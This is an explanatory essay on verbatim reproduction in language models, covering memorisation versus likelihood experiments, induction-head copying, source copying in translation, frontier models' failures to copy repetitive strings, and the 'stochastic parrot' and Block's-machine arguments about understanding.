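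The licence and the counting sequence both score zero, but for different reasons. The model has plainly memorised the licence's wording, but removing one copy changes nothing because the others remain. A score of zero therefore shows only that the model didn't depend on the item the researchers removed. They would have to remove every copy and near-copy to find out whether it depended on the wording.

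Training a new pair of models for every text would take too much compute, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300. This let them use the same 400 models to calculate a score for any document. Their measure M was the share of tokens for which the model's top choice was correct.

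Training on a templated text only slightly improved models' predictions of it. Two news items announced new stock options in nearly identical words and differed mainly in the company, date and prices. Training on either item raised the share of its tokens that models predicted correctly by less than four percentage points. The gain was 28 points for a report about a suspended Texas student and 65 for an old press release in capital letters. Gains were largest for texts of medium difficulty, because models predicted the easiest texts well without training on them and could not learn the hardest ones even with training. These effect sizes do not apply to ordinary language models, because each of the 400 models went through its training data 60 times.

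A substitute that takes less compute is a version of the same model saved before it trained on the text. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* used such a version for its comparison.

### Deleting texts and training again

The most direct test is to delete texts that a model can complete from the training data, train a new model from scratch, and see whether it can still complete them. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this with models of up to 2.8 billion weights in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained each model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether it produced the next 25. The model with 1.6 billion weights completed 151,598 of these openings exactly. They deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token sequences,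 which removed only about 0.05% of the data, and trained a new model on the rest. It still completed about 40% of the deleted sequences.

Liu and colleagues found that the data still contained near-copies, which weakens what would otherwise look like strong support for likelihood as the cause. They picked some of the surviving texts at random and searched the original training data for passages that differed from them by only a few edits. They found at least one for every text they checked.

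The published examples show why a model can still reproduce a text that was deleted from its training data. One is a genealogy site's page about the surname Mienert-barth, in wording the site also uses for other surnames. Another gives the phase of the moon on 29 March 2051. Deleting one such page leaves similar pages in the data. The model learns everything from them except the surname or the date, which is in the prompt.

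Liu and colleagues therefore tried stricter deletion. In the strictest version, they removed any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the completed sequences. The model could still complete about 1% of the sequences after this. Most of these followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, and the researchers found no sign of anything more creative.

Neither figure measures how much of the exact output is due to likelihood rather than memory of the wording. The 40% is too high because it includes texts that had near-copies in the training data. The 1% is probably too low because the strictest deletion removed almost a third of the training data, including many ordinary phrases that help a model learn to predict text in general. The test also checked only 25 tokens, half the usual number, which makes correct guesses more common.

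Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment of deleting exact copies with a larger training run. They took 1,000 sequences that a version of OLMo 2 with about 1.5 billion weights could complete, removed the exact copies, and retrained the model on 210 billion tokens. The retrained model completed 74.4% of the sequences. Many of the texts the original model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, such as a genealogy company's invitation to "grow your tree". The objection about near-copies is even stronger here, because licences circulate in many slightly different layouts, which the researchers did not try to remove.

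### Building an unseen text from fragments

Liu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, trying to make models reproduce text they had never been trained on in its exact form. They chose recent passages of about 250 tokens, including part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights on up to 2,000 altered versions of each passage.

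One version of the experiment cut the passage into overlapping fragments and surrounded each with random tokens. If the passage were the numbers 1 to 6, one training example might contain 1, 2, 3 followed by noise, and another might contain 3, 4, 5 with noise on either side. The model would then have to join the fragments where they overlap. Models mostly failed to do this with fragments of 25 tokens, and only some succeeded with fragments of 100. Making the overlaps longer had little effect.

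Replacing scattered tokens with random ones worked much better. Even when each token had a 50% chance of replacement, the smallest model learned to write out the whole passage. Different versions had lost different tokens, so together they still contained the complete text. In a poster about the work, Liu and colleagues report that about ten weight updates were enough.

The models learned the newspaper article's wording from the altered versions. They could not have guessed it, because the article was published after their training. The results therefore reflect exposure, though they are sometimes easy to misread as evidence for likelihood. The experiment shows that a search for exact matches can miss such exposure completely, which weakens any argument that a model must have worked a text out for itself because the text is not in its training data.

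### The pull of likely text

Likelihood can also lead a model to write a familiar text when the task calls for a different one. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with simple ciphers that replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Every coded message has exactly one correct solution, so whether that solution is a common kind of sentence should make no difference.

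GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the solution was an ordinary sentence from a news site, but 13% when it was a jumble of words such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

McCoy and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of an output given an input to two other quantities:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right is how well a proposed solution accounts for the coded message. The second is how probable that solution is as a piece of text, regardless of the message. A perfect decoder would set the first factor to zero for every solution but the correct one, so the second factor would have no effect. If the decoder is uncertain, the first factor is above zero for several solutions, and the more common wording has an advantage. The researchers claim only that a model's errors should look as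 if it calculated these two factors separately, not that it actually does so.

They then changed single words to make otherwise normal sentences odd. When the solution was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 ended the sentence with "own". It also changed "beige responsibility" to "big responsibility". When each letter was shifted by ten places, which is rare online, GPT-4 could decode almost nothing, and some of its answers were unrelated to the message. It decoded a sentence about a professor who had founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This was exact recall of a speech that is so probable as text because it appears so often in the training data. The wrong answers to altered riddles probably have a similar cause.

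Later models that reason before answering made fewer of these errors, but likelihood still affected their accuracy. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely solutions to 92% for the most likely. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) also found that models that wrote out their steps were more accurate when the solution was likely.

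The advantage of common tasks over rare ones shrank much more. GPT-4 formed acronyms correctly 76% of the time from the first letters of words, but only 3% of the time from the second letters. o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%, although it used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer task. Models have improved greatly since then, so o1-preview's accuracy on ciphers is a poor guide to how well current models do. But the acronym result suggests that a bias towards common text can persist after the errors have disappeared, because the model may still need more reasoning for rarer tasks.

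### Telling likelihood from exposure

The best evidence of why a model reproduces a passage comes from testing a similar model that never trained on the passage or on anything close to it. If that model also reproduces the passage, statistical likelihood is enough to explain the match. If only the model that trained on the passage can reproduce it, the cause is exposure. For most commercial models, outsiders have neither the training data nor a suitable second model, so they need indirect tests.

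For templates and sequences, changing the details in the prompt can show whether a model is following the pattern or reproducing memorized text. A model that is following the genealogy site's template will continue a page about an invented surname with that surname, and a model that is counting will continue from a different starting number. If the model produces the original surname or number instead, that detail must have come from the weights. This test does not work for a licence, because the wording is the same in every case.

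Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only one model. They compare the probability of a continuation after its own prompt with its average probability after many other prompts drawn from the training data:

ratio = P(continuation | its own prompt) ÷ average P(continuation | other prompts)

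Their example is "The murder was committed by", followed by "John Doe". A model may give that name a high probability because it is a common placeholder. In that case, the name will also be fairly likely after other prompts, so the ratio will be low. A high ratio means that the continuation is tied to this prompt. In the largest LLaMA and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that a standard test would label as memorised had ratios too low to count as memorised. The same was true of about 40% of a set of passages that each occur only once in the training data.

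To check the ratio, Tiwari and colleagues trained small models with and without each of 50 passages from Wikipedia. The ratio correlated fairly well with the counterfactual scores (0.71). However, all 50 passages ended in a name, and the ratio should work best on stock names and phrases and badly on number tables. The row that begins with 269 is likely after row 268 and very unlikely after a random prompt, so its ratio is high even though any model that can count would write it. The same is true of templates that take their details from the prompt. Number tables and these templates together made up 71% of the apparent single-exposure cases in Pythia, so a high ratio is weaker evidence of memorisation than a low ratio is of likelihood.

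In many passages, the model reproduces some tokens because they are statistically likely and others because it saw the passage in training. Huang and colleagues inserted passages into the training data of a small Pythia model and examined about 2,000 tokens from those it memorised. A control model that had not trained on the passages predicted about a quarter of these tokens correctly. The share is probably higher for larger models and ordinary prose, because the control model had only 160 million weights and some of the passages were shuffled text.

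A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this helps. Suppose a model gives 40 of a passage's 50 tokens a probability of 0.99 and the other ten, perhaps names and unusual words, a probability of 0.3. It will produce the whole passage about once in 250,000 attempts. If repeated exposure raises only those ten tokens to 0.95, the model will produce the passage about 40% of the time. If the other 40 tokens had also started at 0.3, the same ten improvements would still leave the model with almost no chance of producing the passage.

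Training also changes a model less when the model already expects the correct token, so a model that predicts ordinary language well has less left to memorise in each passage. This would help explain why later versions of Pythia memorised more from each exposure and usually memorised normal text better than shuffled text.

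## Copying from the prompt

A chatbot can usually repeat a string of random characters that a user pastes into the prompt. The string was not in the model's training data and its characters are hard to predict, so neither repeated exposure nor statistical likelihood explains the match. The model copies the characters from the prompt, and only the procedure for copying comes from training.

Models sometimes use the same procedure to copy text when they shouldn't. For example, translation systems have copied German sentences instead of translating them into English. Explaining such cases requires knowing both how a model copies and why training leads it to copy when the task calls for something else.

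### How an induction head works

Every token in the prompt has its own list of numbers, which the network's layers update one after another. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's. Copying depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer and an induction head in a later one.

Suppose a prompt mentions a waxwing, a kind of bird, and has just begun to mention it again. The model splits the word into three tokens, so the prompt looks like this:

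w | ax | wing | … | w

The previous-token head adds a record of the preceding token to each token's list, so the list for "ax" records that "ax" came after "w". At the end of the prompt, where the current token is "w", the induction head searches the earlier tokens for one that came after a "w", finds "ax", and raises the probability of "ax" as the next token. Once the model has written "ax", the same search finds "wing", which came after "ax". The model can copy a whole passage this way, one token at a time.

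This copying takes two layers because the first "ax" and the second "w" share no information at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. The previous-token head has to add information about the preceding "w" to the first "ax" before the induction head can match it to the second "w".

Nothing in this procedure depends on what the tokens mean. Researchers therefore look for induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. The second half is predictable only by copying from the first. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, score each head as follows:

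score = average of A(s + i, i + 1), for i from 1 to s − 1

Here s is the length of the random sequence, and A(x, y) is the share of the head's attention from position x that goes to position y. Position s + i holds the second occurrence of token i, and position i + 1 holds the token that followed its first occurrence. A perfect induction head would score 1.

Models use several such heads to copy text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts any head that scores above 0.3 and finds 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights. Models of the same size with a built-in copying component needed only four, and they copied better.

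Copying also tends to continue once it starts, because each copied token makes the end of the output look more like the source, which gives the induction heads a clearer match for the next token. According to *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), researchers have linked overactive induction heads to output that repeats in a loop. Models also contain heads that suppress copying.

### Why training produces copying

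Ordinary text often repeats itself. A chapter of *Harry Potter* mentions "the Dursleys" many times, and a Java program is full of "public static void". Şahin and colleagues found that 31.7% of 41.7 billion tokens from the Pile complete a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the same stretch of text. A model that can copy from earlier in the text therefore gets better training scores on nearly a third of its predictions, even if no training example contains an instruction to repeat text.

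To test the effect of this pressure, they trained a one-billion-weight model whose training score ignored those tokens. After 5,000 steps, it correctly continued a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for a model trained normally. A third model, whose training score ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens, reached 93.5%. The loss of copying therefore came from which tokens were ignored, not from the smaller amount of training.

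Induction heads appear quite suddenly during training, around the time models get better at using information in the prompt. Some researchers have suggested that other abilities to learn from a prompt grow out of these heads. Şahin and colleagues' experiment also tested this popular hypothesis, using 34 tasks in which the prompt contains five examples and the model has to give an answer it cannot simply copy. In one task, the prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, and the model has to give the capital of Egypt.

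The normal model scored 20.6% on average, and the model with weak copying scored 19.5%. When the researchers kept the correct answer out of the examples, the normal model scored 15.1% and the model with weak copying scored 22.1%. Some of the normal model's success had come from repeating an answer that happened to be in the prompt.

These models are small and have low scores, and the altered one still had some weak induction heads. But the altered model lost most of its ability to copy without getting worse at tasks that require something other than copying. This is evidence against treating exact copying as the basis of what a model can do with a prompt.

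Removing copying from a trained model does not automatically improve its other answers, though. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) describes a test in which researchers silenced the 16 strongest induction heads in a Pythia model. In two comparisons, the model's accuracy on combinations shown in the prompt fell from 66% to 26% and from 81% to 56%. Accuracy on combinations missing from the prompt rose only from 3% to 7% and from 5% to 11%, so copying had hidden very little ability to answer them.

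### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that besides token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, language models have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. Similarly, a person copying an English sentence does not usually work letter by letter.

They separated the two by testing how far ahead each head's information reaches. They gave a model a run of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", then repeated the random tokens so that the word was due next. They recorded a single head's output there and inserted it into a second prompt that did not contain the word. A head that carries only the next token can help the model predict "w". If the inserted output also made the model more likely to write "ax" one step later, the head must have carried information about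 more of the word.

The two kinds of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama 2 7B is about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attend to "window", the next token to be written. Its concept heads attend to "ane", because models tend to gather information about a word at its last token. Few heads were among the highest scorers on both measures.

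Feucht and colleagues then disabled each group in turn by replacing the heads' output with its average over ordinary text. They gave the model lists of ten words to repeat, translate, or replace with synonyms or antonyms. Without its main concept heads, Llama 2 7B got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy. Without its main token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. It could still copy a list of English words with either group disabled, since either kind of head can do it.

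Disabling token heads had a more striking effect on whole sentences. The researchers gave Llama 2 7B a sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire* twice, to encourage it to copy, and let it continue. The intact model reproduced the sentence exactly, but with 32 token heads disabled it paraphrased. The original begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", and the altered model began "I have reread my comments on his lines". It also replaced "in many cases" with "many times" and moved a phrase about opalescent light to the end of the sentence. Llama 3 8B, treated the same way, rewrote a four-line Python loop as a single line that was meant to do the same job.

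The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition that can follow a brain injury. One patient read "canary" aloud as "parrot" and "college" as "school", so he could still access the words' rough meanings but not their spelling.

The paraphrases are selected examples, and disabling 32 heads was a compromise, because disabling many more stopped the models from copying at all. The results for Pythia were also less clear than for the other three models. But the word-list tests used 1,024 prompts per task, and another experiment supports the idea that concept heads carry meaning. The researchers took the output of these heads while Llama 2 was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it while the model was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child".

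Two identical copies can therefore come from different processes. A model must use its token heads to repeat a string of nonsense, but when it repeats an English sentence, it may copy tokens, word meanings or both, and the output alone does not show which.

### Translation systems that return the source

Translation is a good place to study unwanted copying because the copying is easy to recognise. A system that returns its input unchanged has failed, except where the input is a name, a number or a word that the two languages share. This failure differs from recalling a standard translation from training, since the copied words come from the user's sentence.

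One cause is training examples in which the "translation" is the same text as the original. Developers of translation systems collect pairs of sentences from websites that exist in two languages, and many such sites leave their menus, copyright notices or whole paragraphs untranslated. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Auli and colleagues, 2018), a study of now outdated systems, found that between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs in two standard training collections were copies. A pair counted as a copy if at least half of the distinct words in the two sentences appeared in both.

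The system they trained to translate English into French produced copies more often than that, and the rate rose when it searched more thoroughly for a translation. With greedy decoding, 2.6% of its outputs were copies. With beam search, the share was 2.9% when the system kept five candidates, 3.2% for ten and 3.5% for twenty.

This happens because the probability of copying rises once copying has begun. At the first token, the system gave a copy a low probability, about equal to the share of copies in its training data, as expected of a well-trained predictor. After three copied tokens, it was almost certain to continue copying, because outputs in the training data that start with several words of the source nearly always repeat the rest.

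An example with invented numbers shows how a translation system can give a copy of the source sentence a higher probability than a good translation. Suppose both are 20 tokens long. The system gives each token of the translation a probability of 0.75, because more than one word is usually acceptable. It gives the first three tokens of the copy 0.02, 0.5 and 0.8, and every later one 0.99. Multiplying the token probabilities gives about 0.007 for the copy and 0.003 for the translation.

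| Output (invented figures) | First token | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.75 | about 0.3% |
| Copy of the source | 0.02 | about 0.7% |

Greedy decoding never finds the copy because it discards the copy's unlikely first token. A search that keeps twenty candidates may retain that token long enough to reach the complete copy, which is more probable than any single translation. Each translation has a low probability only because many others are also acceptable.

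This system translated competently into French with the same weights that produced the copies. In a blind comparison of 500 sentences, three professional translators preferred the system's version 46.4% of the time and the human translation 42.0%.

To confirm that copied pairs were the cause, Ott and colleagues trained more systems on a smaller collection without any, first as it was and then with some of the translations replaced by copies. When 1% of the pairs were copies, a system that kept twenty candidates lost 3.3 BLEU points. At 10%, every system except the greedy one lost more than half its score.

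Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much German-to-English translation worsened when they added untranslated German sentences to clean training data, in amounts from 5% to 100% of its size. They compared a neural system with an older statistical one, which assembled translations from a table of matching phrases.

| Untranslated pairs added | Neural system (BLEU) | Statistical system (BLEU) |
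|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| 5% | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| 20% | 5.6 | 23.8 |
| 100% | 3.2 | 21.1 |

With 10% added, 57% of the neural system's outputs needed fewer edits to match the German source than to match the correct English translation. With 20% added, 60% were identical to the source. The statistical system returned at most one exact copy from the whole test set.

These amounts are plausible, since Khayrallah and Koehn checked 200 pairs from a large collection of web text by hand and found that 4% were untranslated. When they added pairs in which both sentences were English, the neural system's score fell by at most half a point. The system had apparently learned from the copied German pairs to copy German sentences, rather than to copy any input.

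A translation system can learn to copy from pre-training as well as from copied pairs. Many developers start with a model already trained on general text. In *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied a model trained to restore damaged sentences. About 65% of the tokens in that task only need to be copied, compared with less than 10% in translation.

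After 100 steps of translation training, the pretrained model copied 89% of its words, while a model trained from scratch copied none. By the end of training, the pretrained model's rate had fallen to 10.8%, and the other's had risen to 9.3% as it learned to copy names and numbers. In the human translations, 8.5% of words were copied. The pretrained model made more copying mistakes, such as leaving the English word "Marshal" in a German sentence, but it still scored about one BLEU point higher.

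Liu, Wang and colleagues then multiplied the probability of every word that appeared in the source by 0.7. The share of copied words that were wrong fell from 27.6% to 16.8%, and the translations improved. The weights did not change, so the system already had better translations available for many of the words it had been copying.

### Source copying by general-purpose models

General-purpose language models can also return the source text instead of translating it, even though they do not train mainly on pairs of sentences. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on ordinary text in nine languages and saved a version after every 185 million tokens. They did not deliberately include translated pairs, but the web pages contained some. They showed each saved version five words with their translations and asked it to translate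 a sixth.

The model learned to copy first. After 9.5 billion tokens, it correctly repeated a word 94.1% of the time when prompted to do so. At about the same stage, up to 56.3% of its answers to the translation prompts were wrongly copied words. At first it often copied one of the translations in the examples, and later it more often copied the word it was supposed to translate. All five examples showed a word changing from one language to the other, so nothing in the prompt indicated that the model should repeat a word.

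After about 11 billion tokens, the model began to translate words that share no tokens with their translations, and copying declined from then on. The copying that remained was sometimes useful, as with "incorrectamente", which is the same word in Spanish and Portuguese. In other cases it caused errors. When asked to translate the German word "irrtümlich" ("mistaken") into French, the model copied the first token, "irr", and completed it as "irréparable".

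The model had some ability to translate before its answers showed it. The researchers inserted the middle layers from earlier versions of the model between the lowest and highest layers of the final version. With middle layers from halfway through training, the combined model reached 90% of the final accuracy. A model that wrongly copied a word at that stage could therefore already have learned something about translating it.

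The researchers also found a small group of weights in the lowest three layers that affects whether the model copies. Doubling these weights in the final model almost tripled its copying. Halving them reduced the copying of source words and lowered translation accuracy by less than four percentage points, mostly on words where copying had been correct. Adjusting these weights can therefore increase or reduce copying in this model without much effect on its ability to translate. The final model was still a weak translator, with an accuracy of 32.1%, and it was trained too briefly to show what happens in a mature model.

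Larger models still copy from the prompt in some settings. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) tested translation systems built on large language models and found that untranslated English sentences were among their most common invalid outputs. One system, LlaMAX, failed to produce Turkish or Japanese for more than 99% of the sentences. That figure includes output in any wrong language, so the share of plain copies is unknown.

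The best evidence about a stronger model comes from newly invented languages. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, generated pairs of these languages and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the grammar and vocabulary of both, along with a sentence to translate. Since the words were new, the model could not have memorised any translations.

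GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and the shortest sentences. As the grammars grew to thousands of rules, its accuracy fell sharply, and leaving source words unchanged became one of its most frequent errors. In one case, it wrote a sentence in the Cyrillic alphabet, as the target language required, but left the last word in Latin letters. GPT-5 also often chose the wrong word from the target language or left a word out. Copying seems to be one of several errors the model makes when it fails to find the right entry in a long list, and it translates correctly when the list is short.

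### Strings that frontier models fail to copy

Language models copy a lot of text when nobody asks them to, but they often fail to copy text on request. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (June 2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested five leading models of the time: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. Each model failed to reproduce a substantial share of strings that fitted easily into its prompt, although language models had reached gold-medal standard in olympiad mathematics the year before.

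The strings were simple and repetitive. One kind consisted of the letters "a" and "b" in random order, with "a" making up 95%. To make another kind, the researchers started with a single 0 or 1, then repeatedly wrote the string out twice with a random digit between the two copies. Starting from 0, this might give 010, then 0101010, then 010101000101010. The strings were between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long.

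A third test was closer to ordinary work. The models received 200 to 500 measurements from an invented physics experiment, such as the readings of a swinging pendulum, and had to write them out as a Python list. The readings repeated in cycles of two to ten values.

Accuracy fell as the strings got longer, often to well below 50%. This was partly because of the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong if it had a single wrong symbol. A model that copied each symbol correctly 99.9% of the time would reproduce a 1,000-symbol string in 37% of attempts and a 4,000-symbol string in 2%.

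Wen and colleagues tested the effect of repetition separately, using strings of a fixed length, so strict scoring cannot explain it. They repeated a block of four to ten letters until the string had 1,000 letters, then changed some letters at random. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Qwen all copied the strings less accurately when fewer letters had been changed, even though a person would find these more regular strings easier to describe.

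Wen and colleagues think the cause is local matching. In principle, a model could copy by position, writing the first symbol of the source, then the second, and so on. Or it could copy by context, finding where the last few symbols it wrote appear in the source and writing the symbol that follows them. An induction head copies by context.

Copying by context fails when the same few symbols occur more than once with different continuations. For example, a model copying the string "ababaa" might find its place by matching the last three letters it wrote. After writing "aba", it finds two matches in the source, one followed by "b" and the other by "a", so it can't determine the next letter from the match. In ordinary prose, a few words are usually enough to identify a place in the text. In a string that repeats one block a hundred times, a few symbols match nearly everywhere, and the model can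 miss an altered letter or lose count of the repetitions. The model's tendency to write likely text may add to the problem, since an altered letter is unlikely given the repetitions before it.

Copying by position avoids this problem but is harder to learn. Models usually represent position through the distance between two tokens. When a model copies 50 tokens, each token lies a little over 50 places after its source. For 500 tokens, the distance is a little over 500, so the model must work out a new distance for every length. Wen and colleagues proved that a network with one layer and the usual kind of position information cannot copy all strings of zeros and ones up to length five. They also proved that two layers can be enough, so the architecture of large models does not rule out exact copying, although training seems to produce a different solution.

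The evidence for this account comes from small models. Wen and colleagues trained a two-layer model to copy strings of up to 100 symbols and examined where its heads attended. Some attended to the markers at the beginning and end of the string, which copying by position requires. Others attended to matching contexts. When the model made a mistake, its last layer also gave weight to wrong tokens near the correct one, at regular intervals. The researchers conclude that models use a mixture of both methods, and that copying by position breaks down on long strings while matching contexts breaks down on repetitive ones. They could not look inside most of the frontier models, so for those the account is a conjecture, though it fits both kinds of failure.

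An experiment that changed how models represent position supports this. The researchers gave each token a row and a column, starting a new row at each line break, so that a symbol and its copy on the next line are always in the same column. They trained two models with 1.4 billion weights, one with this system and one with the usual one, then gave both the same extra training in copying. In the longest test, the model with rows and columns copied 61.8% of the random strings and 87.3% of the doubled strings, while the usual model copied none. Their average scores on common-sense and knowledge tests were almost the same, at 46.8% and 45.9%.

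The failures matter in practice because a model working as an agent often has to copy settings or data exactly. They may depend on the test conditions. Gemini ran with little reasoning before its answer, and DeepSeek and Qwen ran with none. A model that can reason at length might number the symbols or copy them in short pieces.

Exact copying is a poor measure of general ability, because models that can solve difficult mathematical problems fail at it, while very simple ones can excel. With rows and columns, a network with one layer and two attention heads, trained only to copy strings of up to 100 symbols, made no mistakes on strings up to a thousand times longer.

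## The view that copying shows memory without understanding

Almost everyone accepts that exact copying can happen without understanding, as when a photocopier reproduces a page. People disagree about what a language model's copying shows about the rest of its output. On one view, a model's ability to reproduce pages of a novel shows how it works in general, and its answers to new questions come from the same store of text.

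The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. Language models reproduce long passages word for word.
2. Reproducing a passage requires only stored form, meaning the sequence of words without what they mean.
3. Models produce the rest of their output in the same way.
4. Therefore, the fluency of their output is no sign of understanding.

Even if fluency is no sign of understanding, a fluent model might still understand. Anyone who wants to show that models understand nothing therefore needs a further argument.

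### Who holds which premise

Most people associate this view with the phrase "stochastic parrot". Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed". They call it stochastic because probabilities guide the stitching, and in their account meaning plays no part. They argue that the output seems coherent because readers interpret it as they would a person's words, by guessing at the speaker's beliefs and intentions, even though nobody meant anything by it.

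The "stochastic parrot" argument doesn't rest on copying, despite its name, because stitching pieces of text together produces new sentences as well as old ones. Bender, Gebru and colleagues discuss exact reproduction separately, as a privacy risk, since someone might extract personal details from a model. To support their claim that models lack understanding, they cite experiments in which models did worse after researchers removed accidental clues from test questions, and they argue that text alone gives a model no access to meaning.

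The argument about meaning comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They accept that a system can produce convincing text from form alone, at least for a while. The octopus that imitates a person in their main thought experiment can write new sentences, and their argument does not depend on models reciting their training data.

Bender still defends the phrase. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, a summary of an interview from June 2026, she meant it as a description of models that produce fluent text without understanding, not as an insult or a label for all AI.

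Other critics base their argument directly on copying, including the journalist Alex Reisner in The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026). An extract in the AI Incident Database describes tests of four commercial models on thirteen books, in which Anthropic's Claude produced nearly the whole text of four, including *1984* and *Frankenstein*. Reisner concludes that models "don't 'learn'—they copy". *The Fallacy of Compression* quotes this line and objects that describing training as compression is "technically accurate but thoroughly misleading". It also quotes a 2025 hearing in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, where a speaker said that, in the view of the plaintiffs' expert, the model just repeats its training data.

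The full argument therefore combines Reisner's evidence, and his claim that models copy in general, with a conclusion that Bender and her co-authors reached for different reasons. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, attributes something like this combined argument to them. According to him, they think filling in missing words is "essentially a memorization task", which a parrot could do. Many people who use the phrase probably mean this, but neither paper argues it.

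### How much reproduction the argument needs

The claim that models reproduce long passages is the easiest of the three premises to defend. The main objection is that the famous examples are unrepresentative. In the 200-book study, most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Models may also reproduce some passages, such as tables of consecutive numbers, without any memory of the text.

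A critic can answer that the premise requires only that models sometimes recite at length, and that tests on books published after training rule out lucky guesses as the general explanation. This is correct, but it weakens the rest of the argument, because the rarer recitation is, the less reason there is to treat it as representative of everything a model writes.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that stored text could in principle produce a whole conversation. He was criticising the idea that intelligence consists in behaving intelligently. The best-known version of this idea uses the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Because a judge can be gullible or prejudiced, Block first improved the definition, making intelligence the capacity to respond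 sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that no judge thinks to make.

He then described a machine that has this capacity without being intelligent. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only a limited amount in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. A large team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible, perhaps by working out what one particular person would say. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second line. After the judge's next remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three lines typed so far, picks one, and types its fourth line.

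The machine would pass the test, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun in advance. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is good at chess. Someone who knows only English could likewise hold a conversation in Chinese by memorising enough replies.

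Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He allows that this process need not resemble human thought, so Martians with very different minds could be as intelligent as people. But he considers some processes, such as searching a list, too simple to count as intelligent.

He also says that the machine is unintelligent because it only searches a list, not because it echoes other people. An identical machine formed by cosmic accident, with no programmers behind it, would be just as unintelligent. A critic of language models therefore cannot apply the example just by showing that a model sometimes retrieves stored text, since the model may do other things as well.

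Some philosophers reject the example itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, reveals its lack of intelligence. Block had considered one version of this objection, that a machine with recorded replies could not discuss the latest news. He answered that the programmers could make it imitate an intelligent castaway who has heard no news for 25 years.

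Another objection to using the example to explain recitation is that a particular act of copying may involve more than form, even if copying requires only form. For instance, the concept heads that Feucht and colleagues found copy the meanings of whole words. The critic's best answer is that the models could still copy nonsense when these heads were disabled. Copying is therefore not evidence of understanding, since it can happen without it, but it is not evidence against understanding either.

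### The size of the table

A language model cannot literally be a machine of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 50 tokens is

50,000⁵⁰ ≈ 10²³⁵

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and 50 tokens make just a couple of sentences.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, so a fairer calculation counts only the sensible ones. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and assumes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. Pairing these sentences gives 10³⁰ sensible passages of roughly 50 tokens each. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training data contains at most 1.5 × 10¹³ passages of that length. Even if the model had memorised all of them, it would hold only about one in 10¹⁷ of the sensible passages.

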